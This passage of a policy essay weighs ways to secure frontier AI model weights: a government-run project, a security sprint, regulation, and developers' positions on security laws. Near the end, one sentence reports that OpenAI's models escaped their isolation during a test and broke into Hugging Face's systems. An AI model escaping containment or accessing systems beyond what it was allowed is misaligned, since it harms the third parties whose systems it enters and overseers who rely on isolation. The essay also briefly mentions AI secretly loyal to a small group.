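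The government would also have trouble paying for such a project. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost more. So Harris and Harris want private investors to keep funding the AI in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security and control.

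### How rivals would respond

China would notice a project of this size and might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state close to dominating AI threatens the others, whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it. They expect the threatened states to sabotage the leader's work, covertly at first and by attacking data centres if necessary. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks concludes that rivals would wreck an American Manhattan Project for AI, because its data centres would be easy to find and its purpose obvious.

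Harris and Harris agree that nobody could hide the project, since it would use too much electricity, but argue that China would be just as likely to sabotage a private company that came close to the same goal. They also doubt that a project would provoke China much further, as it already spies on American companies and in early 2025 announced an AI investment of a trillion yuan, about $137 billion at market exchange rates. This is a good reply to the claim that a government project would create the danger, but the danger remains, and an openly declared race would make it harder for either side to believe the other had limited aims.

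Sabotage also makes theft easier. If an attack destroys the secure site, researchers must stop work or move it somewhere less secure. A project in a race therefore has to guard against attacks on its buildings as well as theft of its files, which gives the armed forces a larger role than RAND's list for SL5 suggests. One commenter on Hendrycks's post doubted the threat of sabotage, arguing that hackers could not disable a data centre for more than days or weeks and that the US has dozens of large ones. If that is right, rivals have less power to deter an American project, and Hendrycks's main objection to it is weaker.

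*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also poses a problem for companies that say they can't do better. Hendrycks thinks protection against superpowers is "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial than protection against terrorists and insiders, which he puts at SL3 or SL4. Major states can deter one another, but nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group. If he is right, companies can provide much of the most important protection themselves.

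### One target or several

Putting all the advanced work in one project would give thieves fewer targets but more to gain from a successful theft. The research group Forethought weighs these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and can't tell which is larger. A single project would probably have better defences, because it would have more money and closer ties to the government. But it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several separate companies would.

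Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have equally good models, and that government help cuts the risk of theft from each to 10%. If the attempts are independent, a thief has a 27% chance of getting at least one model. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% risk if the thief tried no harder. It would be less safe than the three companies only if the extra effort it attracted raised that risk above 27%.

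Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, because China would have the strongest reason to try harder. It sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects at once, by providing the security or requiring it, although it admits it has no special expertise in the subject. Aschenbrenner's argument has to exclude this possibility, but he says little about it.

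Forethought's greatest concern is that a single project would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who could recognise misconduct at another, and each must sell good models to outsiders to stay in business. A single project would have neither check and would work closely with the president. Its leaders could keep the best AI for themselves, and someone could more easily build AI secretly loyal to a small group. For this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", though it warns readers not to be confident either way.

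Aschenbrenner thinks that private control would be worse. He argues that a democracy already trusts its government with nuclear weapons, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained that power. He says the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a reasonable criticism of the companies, but one of his footnotes weakens his argument about government. In it, he says that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. By the same reasoning, a president who controlled the project might not need the officers' cooperation.

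Harris and Harris accept that the danger is serious and want safeguards from the start. They would require several people to approve major decisions and let researchers report problems to overseers without going through their managers. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules later, and has not seen a convincing answer. It suggests limiting a central project to training and testing the basic models, which several companies would then adapt and sell.

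The government might create something close to a single project without formally nationalising anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. By directing enough AI chips to one project, the president might prevent anyone else from training a leading model. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

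### Government help without government ownership

Nevo's plan for a national sprint, published by the Institute for Progress, would provide most of the state's advantages while leaving the companies in private hands. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. The NSA would share methods for finding weaknesses in AI software, and the Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to replace insecure code. Every three months the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with methods that private testers cannot use. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

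The buildings are the most expensive part. The defence or energy department would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These sites could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

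Nevo wants to make SL5 available as an option without yet requiring anyone to use it. Developing it need not slow research, so a company has little reason to stay out of the early work. But Nevo favours the incentive explanation for weak security, and better tools don't change a company's incentives. The sprint would therefore solve the technical half of the problem and leave for later whether companies must adopt what it produces.

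The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a smaller programme in 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Its paper *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, recommends faster work on standards for high-security data centres, a small pilot for running models securely, and an NSA service to look for intruders at AI companies that want it. Rosen chose voluntary measures despite her low opinion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. Voluntary measures could begin quickly, but the companies least worried about theft would be the least likely to sign up.

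Others want the government to take more responsibility. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the government should assist AI companies because America's lead over China is only months long. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat these companies' security as its own responsibility and not as "a private business decision". They address the president, who could act sooner than Congress. Their principle supports compulsion as well as assistance, since a government responsible for these companies' security would have to act if one of them declined its help.

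### Lessons from seven other regimes

The US already makes companies in several dangerous industries meet security standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven such regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government or industry bodies set them up because they thought the market alone would not produce enough security. The regimes worked better when they had a capable overseer, clear requirements, reliable inspections and real penalties. When one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more security gaps.

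From these cases and interviews with experts, Mitch and colleagues worked out four options for AI:

- **Standards enforced by law.** Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. It would inspect companies, try to break into their systems, and suspend those that refused to comply.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** A developer would have to meet security standards before it could sell to the government.
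- **Industry certification.** Companies would agree on standards, pay outside auditors and publish the results.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own practices, but could get intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks from the government.

RAND expects the legal standards to give the most security and impose the greatest burden. It thinks only they, of the four options, have much chance of producing industry-wide defences against states. Authorisation wouldn't cover developers willing to give up federal customers, so the government couldn't make it very strict. An industry body might ask too little in order to keep its members, though its engineers would know which rules were practical. These judgements are based on other industries, none of which had to protect a file that would be a rival superpower's top target.

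Mitch and colleagues say that the choice should depend partly on how dangerous AI is. Strict government rules may be justified if officials believe that advanced AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, while voluntary schemes make more sense if they think the danger is milder. Several AI companies say publicly that a catastrophe is possible, which is an argument for the strictest option if they mean it.

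*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is one such strict proposal. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they do with nuclear sites and dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months. Examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

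The administration has already shown that it can compel AI companies without owning them. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action kept two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the unpublished terms on which the government now reviews new models a "de facto" licensing system. So far the government has used this power mainly over the release of models, but it could use similar power to require better protection of model weights.

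The table compares the main choices. Where the authors give no timetable, it shows what each option would have to wait for.

| Option | Who pays | Who decides | How soon | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | Investors for the AI, government for security | The president and Congress | After new buildings, so years | Inability, and racing between US companies |
| Nevo's sprint | Mostly government | The White House and agencies, with adoption left open | Two to three years | Inability |
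| Rosen and Covino's voluntary measures | Mostly government | Each company decides whether to join | Threat detection soon, the pilot later | Part of inability |
| Standards enforced by law | Mostly companies | Congress, then a regulator | After a new law | Poor incentives or disbelief |
| Authorisation for federal use | Companies that want federal customers | The White House budget office | After new purchasing rules | Poor incentives, in part |
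| Industry certification | Companies | The companies together | After they agree | Fear of acting alone |

Money and expertise do little to improve security at a company that would rather spend its engineers' time on the next model. A legal duty can't produce a tamper-resistant chip that nobody has designed, so a law requiring SL5 next year would amount to a ban on training advanced models. Someone who thinks both problems are real would combine the sprint with legal standards that rise as the technology becomes available.

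The timing explanation, that companies plan to add protection later, calls for a law requiring stronger safeguards before each new level of AI ability. A company that sincerely plans to add them should not object, because it would lose only the freedom to change its mind, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Where developers stand on compulsion

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) argues that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control, and should place similar duties on companies that host models and on the people who use them. OpenAI wrote this after its own models, during a test with reduced safeguards, escaped from the systems meant to isolate them and broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

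If OpenAI supported a law that required SL4 by a fixed date, with government inspectors to check, that would be strong evidence that its leaders fear theft, because the law would force it to restrict its researchers and redesign its data centres. Support for a law requiring only reasonable care would reveal less, since OpenAI could argue that it already complies.

California's SB 1047, which included a duty to guard against theft, was the closest thing to a test of whether the companies would support a real security law. OpenAI opposed it in 2024 and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This support was lukewarm,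 but the bill would have bound Anthropic itself, and most of its rivals opposed it. The evidence is limited because security was a small part of the bill, and a company could have had good reasons to dislike the rest.

Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to protect against states, saying that acting alone would achieve little. A law requiring all leading American developers to meet SL4, roughly the level Anthropic now recommends, would answer much of that objection, though it would not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic's explanation would be much more convincing if it campaigned for such a law as hard as companies have campaigned over copyright and chip exports.

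Google DeepMind has pointed out that security does less good when other developers don't match it. This is also an argument for a binding common rule, but Google did not ask for one in its 2025 submission.

A company's opposition to a security rule is evidence of what it believes about the danger only if the company could comply. Even a developer that feared theft might oppose a law requiring SL5 immediately, because a regulator could suspend it for failing to do the impossible. That excuse wouldn't apply to a law that required SL3 now and SL4 once suitable chips and software were on sale. A developer could still object that the regulator was incompetent or that foreign rivals would gain, but not that compliance was impossible or would let its American competitors pull ahead.
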